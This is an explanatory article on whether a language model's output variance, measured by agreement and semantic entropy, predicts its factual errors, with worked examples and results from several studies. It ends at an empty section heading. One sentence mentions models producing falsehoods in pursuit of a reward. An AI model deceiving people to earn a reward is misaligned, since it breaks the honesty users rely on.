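# Does a language model's output variance track its factual errors? The evidence across model sizes

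## What is output variance, and how is it compared with truth?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a large body of writing. If asked the same question ten times, it may give the same answer every time or several different ones. Output variance is how much those answers differ in meaning. A factual error is an answer that contradicts the accepted reference answer. Anyone who can rerun a model can measure its output variance without knowing the subject, but finding an error requires a reference answer. If models varied mostly on the questions they got wrong, users could find likely errors without a reference answer by asking the same question again.

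The idea took its present form between 2022 and 2024. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of samples that gave the most common answer was also highly correlated with accuracy. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the idea to facts about people. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 write encyclopedia-style biographies and scored each sentence by how well 20 further samples supported it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures variation in meaning rather than wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large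 language models using semantic entropy*, revised the method and tested it on newer models.

GSM8K tests reasoning, because each question supplies the facts and the model has to work out the answer. Writing a biography tests factual recall, which depends on whether the model learned the facts in training. A result on one task may not hold on the other.

### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a procedure called the decoder picks one token, and that token joins the text. Then the whole computation runs again on the longer text. For a token with score zᵢ the probability is

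pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each choice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

| Score of the token | Chance at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
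| −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Each token has the same score in every column. Only the temperature changes, which alters the chance of picking a token other than the top-scoring one. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software instead takes the top-scoring token every time, which is known as greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, the decoder draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, whose sequence is fixed by a starting number called the seed. Under otherwise identical conditions, the same seed gives the same answer, and a new seed may give a different one.

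Each token the model samples becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next scores, so an unlikely first name or first digit affects everything after it. Two runs that first differ at a single token can therefore end in different answers.

Output variance therefore depends on a model's settings as well as the model itself. The toy model above is far more variable at temperature 2 than at 0.5, though its knowledge is the same at both. Comparing two models' output variance means little unless the temperature is known for both.

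### Three sources of variation

Repeated answers can differ because of a change in the random seed, a change in the wording of the question, or rounding inside the computer. Researchers usually compute agreement and semantic entropy by sampling several answers to a question with fixed wording, so these measures capture the effect of the seed.

Changing a prompt's wording is a separate experiment that can be run without random sampling. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding to test 13 models on sets of paraphrases covering factual recall and mathematical reasoning. For some models, up to 47% of the sets produced conflicting results.

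In a second paper, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of rewording a question with that of sampling another answer to the same wording. They gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five samples per wording at temperature 0.7. One of the models was Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which has eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording had the larger effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

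The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of which it got about 1% right. These experiments counted changes between right and wrong answers, so a model that is nearly always wrong shows almost none, even if it gives five different wrong answers to the same question. Output variance would capture the differences among those five answers because it compares them with each other.

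Some researchers try to split total variation into parts. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) separates "paraphrase uncertainty" from "sampling uncertainty". *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) adds a component for gaps in knowledge, which it estimates by comparing several models. These parts cannot be cleanly separated. The second paper notes that an ambiguous question can also increase the variation between samples by spreading probability over several readings.

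Numerical noise can make a model's output vary even at temperature zero. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting differences are tiny but can change which token is chosen when the top two scores are close.

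*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a 235B Qwen3 model produced 80 different texts when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the underlying routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were the same.

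The eighty texts don't all differ in meaning, though. Even the first split involves no contradiction, because Queens is part of New York City. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also counts differences in wording. At temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini produced different text about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. Part of that gap may come from the systems that serve the models rather than the models themselves.

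The noise usually has a small effect on correctness, and it shows up mainly where the probabilities were already split. In the second paper by Faghih and colleagues, repeated greedy runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that rounding matters for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

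### Agreement and semantic entropy

The simplest measure of variance is agreement, the share of sampled answers that fall in the largest group when answers are grouped by meaning. High agreement means low variance. Grouping is trivial for multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single letter, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out. Free text is harder to group because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

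Kuhn and colleagues show that counting different wordings of the same answer separately can overstate output variance. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of this distribution, a standard measure of its spread, is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now names Paris with probability 0.9. Treating the two wordings as one answer lowers the entropy to 0.33.

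Semantic entropy builds this merging into the calculation. It has three steps.

1. Sample. Put the question to the model several times, changing only the seed. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1, with the least likely tokens cut off.
2. Group. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true the other must be true as well. The test takes the question into account: "Paris" alone asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it is equivalent to the full sentence. A new answer joins the first group whose representative it matches in both directions. If it matches none, it starts a group of its own.
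3. Compute. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get p(c), the probability of meaning c. Rescale these so that they sum to 1, and take the entropy:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Many commercial models do not come with access to their probabilities. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues propose a discrete version in which p(c) is the share of samples in group c, and they find that it performs about as well.

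If six of ten answers name one city, three name a second and one names a third, agreement is 0.6. Discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0, while ten different answers give an agreement of 0.1 and an entropy of 2.30.

Agreement and entropy usually move together, but agreement depends only on the size of the largest group. Ten answers split 6 and 4 have an agreement of 0.6, as do ten split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, but the entropy is 0.67 for the first split and 1.23 for the second. Entropy therefore distinguishes a model that alternates between two answers from one that gives a new answer almost every time it departs from its most common one.

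Ten samples can also miss variation. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so a measured entropy of zero doesn't show that the model's answers never vary.

A second model groups the answers by meaning, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to recognise entailment and checked it against 300 hand-labelled cases. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. Some mistakes separate answers that mean the same thing. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and so reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. Other mistakes combine answers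 that differ. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a companion article from the Oxford group behind the method, gives an example in which a model was asked what encephalitis inflames and the method treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer.

The companion article also reports that software bugs made the 2023 results "much worse than they would have been otherwise". The 2024 version fixed the bugs and changed how it estimates entropy from samples. Early figures therefore probably understate how well semantic entropy performs.

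### From variance to truth

These calculations don't use the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. When asked for the target, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes, wrongly, G12D. A variance check would flag that question. If the model had answered G12D every time, the variance would have been zero even though the answer was wrong, which is a self-consistent error. Variance can also be considerable when the majority answer is correct, for example when six of ten answers are right and four are wrong. Measuring how closely variance tracks error therefore requires questions whose answers are already known.

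To compare output variance with truth, researchers must first choose which answer to mark as true or false, because variance is measured across a set of answers and truth is judged one answer at a time. Some researchers mark the majority answer. Farquhar and colleagues marked an extra answer, drawn at a temperature of 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best attempt.

The other decision is how to mark the answer. For mathematics and multiple choice, software compares the answer with the key, after treating forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as equal. For free text, Kuhn and colleagues used Rouge-L, a score for how many words two texts share in the same order, and accepted anything above 0.3. This rule takes little compute but is rather lenient. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the false answer "1 October 1989" shares two words of three, scores 0.67 and passes. The rule can also reject correct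 long answers, because a full sentence overlaps too little with a one-word reference. For full sentences, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference, and checked its judgments against human ones.

Human labelling is also imperfect. Manakul and colleagues had people label 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3 as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate (0.595, where 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.748 when the only labels were accurate and inaccurate.

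Studies also need a rule for scoring refusals. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues marked factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so "I don't know" was not counted as a false statement. In their work on biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues assigned the highest possible uncertainty to any question for which more than half the answers were refusals. Both rules are defensible, but applied to the same answers, they can lead to different findings about how variance relates to error.

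### AUROC and calibration

Once each answer has an uncertainty score and has been marked right or wrong, researchers usually summarize the results with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

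Here are six invented questions, with lower agreement counting as higher uncertainty:

| Question | Agreement | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | Right |
| B | 1.0 | Right |
| C | 0.9 | Right |
| D | 0.8 | Wrong |
| E | 0.8 | Wrong |
| F | 0.7 | Wrong |

Each of the three wrong answers can be paired with each of the three right ones, and the wrong answer has the lower agreement in all nine pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If the model instead repeats its wrong answer to question E in every sample, agreement on E rises to 1.0. E then ties with A and B, which count as half a success each, and scores higher than C, which counts as no success. This one confident mistake in six questions lowers the total from nine successes to seven, and the AUROC to 0.78.

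Calibration is a different test, which measures whether confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If agreement were a calibrated confidence score, about 80% of the questions with an agreement of 0.8 would be answered correctly, but in the table none are. Average agreement is 0.87 and only half the answers are correct, so agreement greatly overstates the probability of being right, even though it ranks the answers perfectly. A score can also match overall accuracy without ranking the answers at all. Giving all six questions a confidence of 0.5 matches the overall accuracy exactly, but the AUROC falls to 0.5 because the score no longer separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

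Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With enough graded answers, one can learn that an agreement of 0.8 corresponds to, say, a 30% chance of being right, and relabel the scale to match. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so relabelling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged and can't correct a score that ranks wrong answers among the reliable ones.

Semantic entropy has to be converted into a probability before its calibration can be measured. Kuhn and colleagues give another reason to prefer AUROC for free text. Calibration measures need the total probability of a correct answer, but a language model assigns probabilities to particular wordings, and nobody can list every correct wording to add up their probabilities.

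AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones regardless of their proportions, so a model that fails on 60% of questions and one that fails on 10% can have the same AUROC. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that a model is accurate, or that the answers left after discarding the most uncertain ones are mostly true. Farquhar and colleagues also report rejection accuracy, which is the share of those remaining answers that are correct. Rejection accuracy rises with the model's overall accuracy as well as with the quality of the uncertainty score, so a larger model can score higher even if its variance tracks its errors no more closely.

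## Why should variance say anything about truth?

Using output variance to find factual errors assumes that variance differs between right and wrong answers. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) proposes two criteria, that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. The first is plausible for a fact the model has learned well, because one answer holds most of the probability and nearly every sample gives that answer. The second is plausible for a fact the model never learned. If asked for the birth year of an obscure chemist, for example, the model may spread its probability over several decades, so its samples vary. But the decoding procedure doesn't guarantee either pattern. A model that learned a wrong date from its training text can repeat it as consistently as a correct one.

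### What disagreement proves

Part of the link needs no assumption about models, only arithmetic. Suppose a question has exactly one right meaning, and sort the samples into groups by meaning. All the right answers are then in a single group, and no group is bigger than the largest one, so

share of samples that are right ≤ agreement

and the share that are wrong is at least 1 − agreement. If ten samples fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, at most 40% of them are right and at least 60% are wrong. High variance therefore guarantees errors among the samples, though the majority answer may still be right.

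Low variance doesn't guarantee correct answers. If all ten samples agree, they are either all right or all wrong, and the inequality is consistent with both cases because it only limits the share of correct answers to at most 100%.

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for computer programs. If two programs written for the same task give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, so the chance that two samples disagree is at most twice the chance that one sample is wrong. In the example above, two answers drawn independently from those shares differ 70% of the time (1 − 0.4² − 0.3² − 0.2² − 0.1²), so the error rate must be at least 35%, a weaker bound than the 60% that agreement gives.

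One study tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, which require writing programs rather than recalling facts. When each model wrote ten programs per task, the programs disagreed on about two-thirds of the tasks where the model made errors. Errors were less common when all ten programs agreed, but the outputs were still wrong 19% of the time on one set and 5% on the other, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks in those sets.

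The inequality fails when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a prime number below ten could answer 2, 3, 5 and 7 with frequencies of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and it would always be right, but its agreement would be only 0.4. For this reason, *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) limits its accuracy bounds for majority voting to tasks where every correct response reduces to the same normalized answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) adds that answers can vary harmlessly when a question is ambiguous or when the model is forced to choose between options but has no preference. The inequality can also fail when software wrongly splits a right answer into two groups, which lowers agreement without any answer being wrong.

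### The same variance at 90% and at 10%

If a model answers a two-choice question correctly with probability p, and each sample scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 whether the model is right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is 0.9 in both cases, and entropy is 0.33 nats. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) derives the same symmetry for groups of separately trained classifiers that choose between two labels. Their disagreement depends on the product of the two vote counts, which stays the same if the counts are swapped.

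When a question has two possible answers, variance is greatest if the model gives each answer half the time (p = 0.5) and zero if it always gives the same one. Variance therefore rises as the error rate goes from 0% to 50%, then falls as the error rate goes from 50% to 100%. Among two-answer questions that a model usually gets wrong, those with the least variance have the highest error rates.

The symmetry weakens when there are more possible answers, because the probability of being wrong can be spread over several of them. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) turns this into a threshold. If no single wrong answer ever gets more than 1/L of the total probability of being wrong, a wrong majority answer can have an agreement of at most 1/L. Any higher agreement therefore proves that the majority answer is right. For example, if L is 2, an agreement above 0.5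 is proof. If one wrong answer gets all the probability of being wrong, L is 1 and no level of agreement can prove that the majority answer is right.

They estimated L for three models that read images, using questions about charts. They redrew each chart in eight styles and compared the answers, rather than resampling. Where the majority answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which would put the threshold at 0.67 to 0.75. Since these are medians, wrong answers were more concentrated than this in about half of the cases, and some of them could pass the threshold. Measuring L also requires reference answers, so it has to be done on a separate set of questions, in the hope that the model's errors are equally spread on the questions being tested.

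Inconsistent answers can be much more likely to be wrong even when most errors are consistent. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) measured consistency with checks such as paraphrasing a question and reordering its answer options. Low-consistency answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong, but 1,213 of the 2,014 errors (60%) were highly consistent. Consistent answers were so much more common that even a low error rate among them produced most of the errors.

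### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Statisticians split error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that scatters. In the textbook version, they train a model many times and compare the results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead keep one trained model fixed and sample from it repeatedly. Graham and colleagues show that for multiple-choice answers their formula comes down, apart from a constant factor and a small approximation, to

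share wrong = (agreement − share right) + (1 − agreement)

The first bracket is the bias and the second is the scatter. The bias cannot be negative, because the share that is right never exceeds agreement. For ten samples in groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the split depends on where the right answer is:

| Right answer | Share wrong | Part that repeats | Part that scatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
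| Group of 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Group of 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group of 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Not among the samples | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Resampling measures only the scatter in the last column, which is the same in every row. Measuring the bias requires the reference answer. In a self-consistent error, the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so the scatter is zero and the whole error is bias.

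Majority voting, the method Wang and colleagues used on GSM8K, removes scatter but not bias. Li and Long (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges exponentially fast on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability 0.6. A vote of nine samples is right 73% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. If the probability is 0.4, the same votes are right 27% and about 2% of the time.

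Li and Long also took nine samples per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems, and it never appeared on more than a fifth of them. Some of these failures may come from a limit of 1,024 tokens per solution, which can cut off long working. The failures are also not all low-variance errors, since a wrong answer can win with only two or three of the nine samples.

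Hägele and colleagues report error-incoherence, which is the scatter divided by the total error. This ratio is different from output variance, although the two are easy to confuse. Graham and colleagues scored two invented cases with the published code. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1, because all of its error is scatter. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. Agreement is 8/9 in both cases, so the two models have the same output variance.

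### When agreement equals the chance of being right

Variance would track errors much more closely if a model's distribution of answers were calibrated, because the share of sampled answers that match the majority answer would then equal the probability that the majority answer is right.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary text prediction might produce this match. Training penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. A model that puts 70% of its probability on its majority answers but is right only 60% of the time could reduce the penalty by moving some probability to other answers. Training should correct such easily fixed mismatches, provided that the model can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone.

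The tests included more than 650 evaluations of models from 0.5B to 72B, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions covered factual recall (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and mathematical reasoning. Base models, which have only had initial training in text prediction, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, but post-training and written-out reasoning often made calibration worse. Temperature also matters, because at temperature zero, agreement among samples is close to 1 on every question, including those the model gets wrong.

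If every answer's share is calibrated, not just the majority answer's, variance gives the average error rate exactly. Over many questions with groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the right answer would be in those groups 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, respectively. A randomly chosen sample would then be right 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) and wrong 70% of the time, which is also how often two samples differ. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves more generally that, under calibration, the expected disagreement between classifiers trained with different random choices equals their expected error.

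But a model can be good at answering questions without being calibrated in this sense. If a model has 70% confidence in one answer and 30% in another, and both figures are accurate, it will be right 70% of the time by always giving the first answer. If it samples the two answers in proportion to its confidence, it will be right only 58% of the time. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues from this that the frequency of an answer need not match the model's confidence in it. A model that always gave its best guess would have zero variance, even when it had little confidence in that guess.

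Even calibrated agreement separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. Suppose a model's agreement is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half, and its accuracy on each half equals its agreement. The AUROC is only 0.74, because a tenth of the high-agreement answers are wrong and half of the low-agreement answers are right.

Small samples add another error. Agreement is the share of answers in the largest group, and chance helps decide which group that is, so measured agreement overstates the true figure on average, as Khanbayov and Kurban note. If a model is split evenly between two answers, its true agreement is 0.5, but measured agreement across ten samples averages 0.62.

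### Testing the assumption directly

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned the assumption into three statements about the answers to a question:

- Sim-Correct: a right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
- Sim-Separate: right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
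- Sim-Any: a right answer is more similar to all the other samples than a wrong answer is.

Only Sim-Any helps a user who doesn't know which answers are right, but the symmetry between 90% and 10% limits it. If nine of ten samples give the right answer and one gives a wrong answer, each right answer matches eight of the other nine samples and the wrong one matches none. If nine give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer, each wrong answer matches eight others and the right one matches none, so Sim-Any is false for that question. Sim-Any can hold across a dataset only if the other questions outweigh the ones like this.

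Xiao and colleagues tested the statements by drawing 30 samples per question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers as the fraction of their combined words that appeared in both. They then used a one-sided t-test to check whether the average similarity was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, across whole datasets and in smaller groups of questions.

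| Task | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, CoQA | Granite 13B, Llama 2 70B |
| Summarizing news | CNN/DailyMail, XSum | Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B |
| Turning questions into database queries | Spider, Spider-Realistic, BIRD | Code Llama 34B, a fine-tuned DeepSeek 33B |

TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual recall, while CoQA tests reading comprehension. All three statements held on average in all eight datasets, and the differences were largest for Sim-Correct. The effect was weaker for summaries, probably because good summaries of the same article can differ a lot. It was also weaker for the fine-tuned model on two of the three sets of database queries. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make wrong answers less varied.

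Two features of the design favour the hypothesis. First, for questions and summaries, an answer counted as right if it shared enough words with the reference, and two answers that both resemble the reference will tend to resemble each other. This scoring therefore partly guarantees Sim-Correct on those tasks. The database results avoid this problem because the researchers ran each query and compared its output with the correct output. Second, mixing temperatures widened the gap between right and wrong answers on question answering, compared with drawing every sample at 0.25.

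Xiao and colleagues used each answer's average similarity to the other samples as a confidence score. This score had a higher AUROC than one based on the model's own token probabilities: 0.80 versus 0.74 on TriviaQA, 0.82 versus 0.75 on CoQA, and 0.74 versus 0.62 on Spider.

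## How well does variance separate right from wrong answers within one model?

Xiao and colleagues compared averages over whole datasets, which can differ even when the individual values overlap a lot. AUROC measures how well variance separates individual wrong answers from right ones. For factual recall in English, reported values range at least from 0.54 to 0.88, depending heavily on the questions, the model and how the samples are scored.

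### The first results

Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, and counted the distinct meanings among them. On 8,000 TriviaQA questions, which test factual recall, the average was 3.89 meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, where the model reads the answer out of a passage, the average was 1.77 for wrong answers and 1.27 for right ones.

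Wrong answers came with more variation on both tasks, but many could still have had none. The wrongly answered CoQA questions averaged 1.77 meanings each. Since every question has at least one meaning, at least 23% of these questions must have had exactly one, with all ten samples in the same group.

The number of meanings, used as an uncertainty score, had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA. Semantic entropy did better, with 0.83 and 0.77. A 9–1 split and a 5–5 split both count as two meanings, but their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69. That difference probably matters more on CoQA, where the answers to most questions had only one or two meanings. OPT 30B was the largest of four sizes tested, and semantic entropy ranked answers better as size increased.

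A year later, Farquhar and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, ranging from 7B to 70B, on five sets of 400 questions. Four of the sets tested factual recall: TriviaQA, NQ-Open (real Google queries), BioASQ (life sciences) and SQuAD. SQuAD questions normally come with a Wikipedia passage, but the researchers withheld it because the models made too few errors when they could read the answer. The fifth, SVAMP, tests mathematical reasoning with elementary-school word problems.

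Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the results were:

| Uncertainty score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): the model sees its own sampled answers and rates one as true or false | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning accounts for the gain of 0.1 over entropy on wordings. The models answered in full sentences, which can be phrased in many ways without changing the meaning. Averages for the model families and sizes all fell between 0.78 and 0.81.

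Longer texts needed an extra step because two versions of a sentence in a biography can differ without contradicting each other. One may describe the person's family and the other their job. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. They extracted 150 factual claims and labelled each true or false by hand. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of these answers and the original claim, averaged over its questions.

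This score had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Discarding the most uncertain claims also left a more accurate set than the alternatives did, until a fifth of the claims had been discarded. Beyond that point, P(True) did slightly better. With only 150 claims, clustered in 21 biographies, small differences like this one could easily be due to chance.

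Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect "confabulations", meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a new seed may change them. They say the method "does not guarantee factuality", because it does not cover systematic failures of reasoning, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, or errors that it repeats from its training data, such as common misconceptions.

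The AUROC of 0.790 counts errors of every kind, not only arbitrary ones, so it understates how well semantic entropy finds arbitrary errors. It is still the relevant figure for someone who wants to find all errors. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that arbitrary errors must be a main category, because the trained classifier could in principle detect other kinds and still scored lower than semantic entropy. That is weak evidence, because the classifier was simple and trained on a few hundred questions, and its lower score may reflect those limits rather than the mix of errors.

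### One model on three subjects

An average over 30 combinations is a poor guide to how one model will do on one subject. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, 2026) tested four small models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and BioASQ covers biomedical research. MedicalQA consists of multiple-choice medical questions rewritten as open ones, and probably mixes recall with clinical reasoning. For each question, they drew ten samples at temperature 1, as Farquhar and colleagues had done, and marked a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

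| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 (64%) | 0.737 (48%) | 0.688 (22%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 (52%) | 0.717 (40%) | 0.648 (23%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 (56%) | 0.777 (36%) | 0.701 (17%) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 (72%) | 0.811 (50%) | 0.772 (23%) |

For Llama 3.2 3B, the same procedure ranks errors very well on trivia and rather poorly on medicine. Some of the spread is noise, because each AUROC comes from only 150 test questions, and Llama got only about 33 of the medical ones right. The standard error is about 0.06 for the medical AUROC and about 0.04 for the biomedical one, so chance could explain the gap between those two, but not the larger gap between trivia and either of them.

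Phillips and colleagues put the weak medical results down to difficulty. AUROC does not depend directly on the proportion of wrong answers, but it does depend on how sharply the questions divide into ones the model knows and ones it doesn't. Here are two invented cases in which agreement is perfectly calibrated:

- On half of the trivia questions agreement is 0.95, and on the other half it is 0.3. The model is right 62.5% of the time, and the AUROC is 0.85.
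- On half of the medical questions agreement is 0.4, and on the other half it is 0.1. The model is right 25% of the time, and the AUROC is 0.70.

In the medical case, the model's confidence is never high. Most of its right answers come from questions it usually gets wrong, so they have the same agreement as many of its wrong answers. This can produce a drop of this size even if the method has no flaw.

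Difficulty can't fully explain the differences in AUROC. Gemma was much less accurate on the biomedical questions than on trivia, yet its AUROC was slightly higher. Ministral's accuracy fell from 72% on trivia to 23% on medicine, but its AUROC fell by only 0.05. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of entropy depends heavily on the model. On trivia, a classifier trained on the model's activations did better than semantic entropy for Qwen (0.888) but worse for Llama and Ministral. The rewritten medical questions may also allow several acceptable answers, which would raise variance even when every answer is correct.

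### Declining the most uncertain questions

People often use uncertainty scores to make a system decline questions that score above a cut-off. To test this, Phillips and colleagues set a target error rate and used 150 questions to find the loosest cut-off that met it. They then applied that cut-off to 150 new questions and measured the error rate among those the system still answered.

On the biomedical questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811 for Ministral, the highest of the four models. But filtering Ministral's answers by semantic entropy, or by either of two related entropy scores, could not reduce the error rate to 15% without leaving all but a trivial share of the questions unanswered. Setting a stricter target did not help, because the actual error rate stayed well above the target.

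The strictest rule for semantic entropy is to answer only when it is zero, which means that all ten samples agree. Every answer in that group has the same score, so entropy cannot separate the right ones from the wrong ones, and the group's error rate is the lowest that any entropy threshold can reach. AUROC can be high even when this error rate is high, because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, and only some of those pairs have zero entropy for both answers.

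Llama 3.2 3B reached lower error rates on trivia, below 15% with semantic entropy alone, while still answering a useful share of the questions. Across targets from 5% to 30%, its actual error rate missed the target by an average of 4 percentage points on trivia, 7 on biomedical questions and 33 on medical ones. The medical figure is so high partly because Phillips and colleagues substituted the model's overall error rate whenever a cut-off left no questions answered. A target of 5% may also be impossible for a model that is wrong 78% of the time. Adding the trained classifier's score reduced Ministral's lowest error rate on the biomedical questions but worsened its results on the medical ones.

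### Mathematics, multiple choice and format rules

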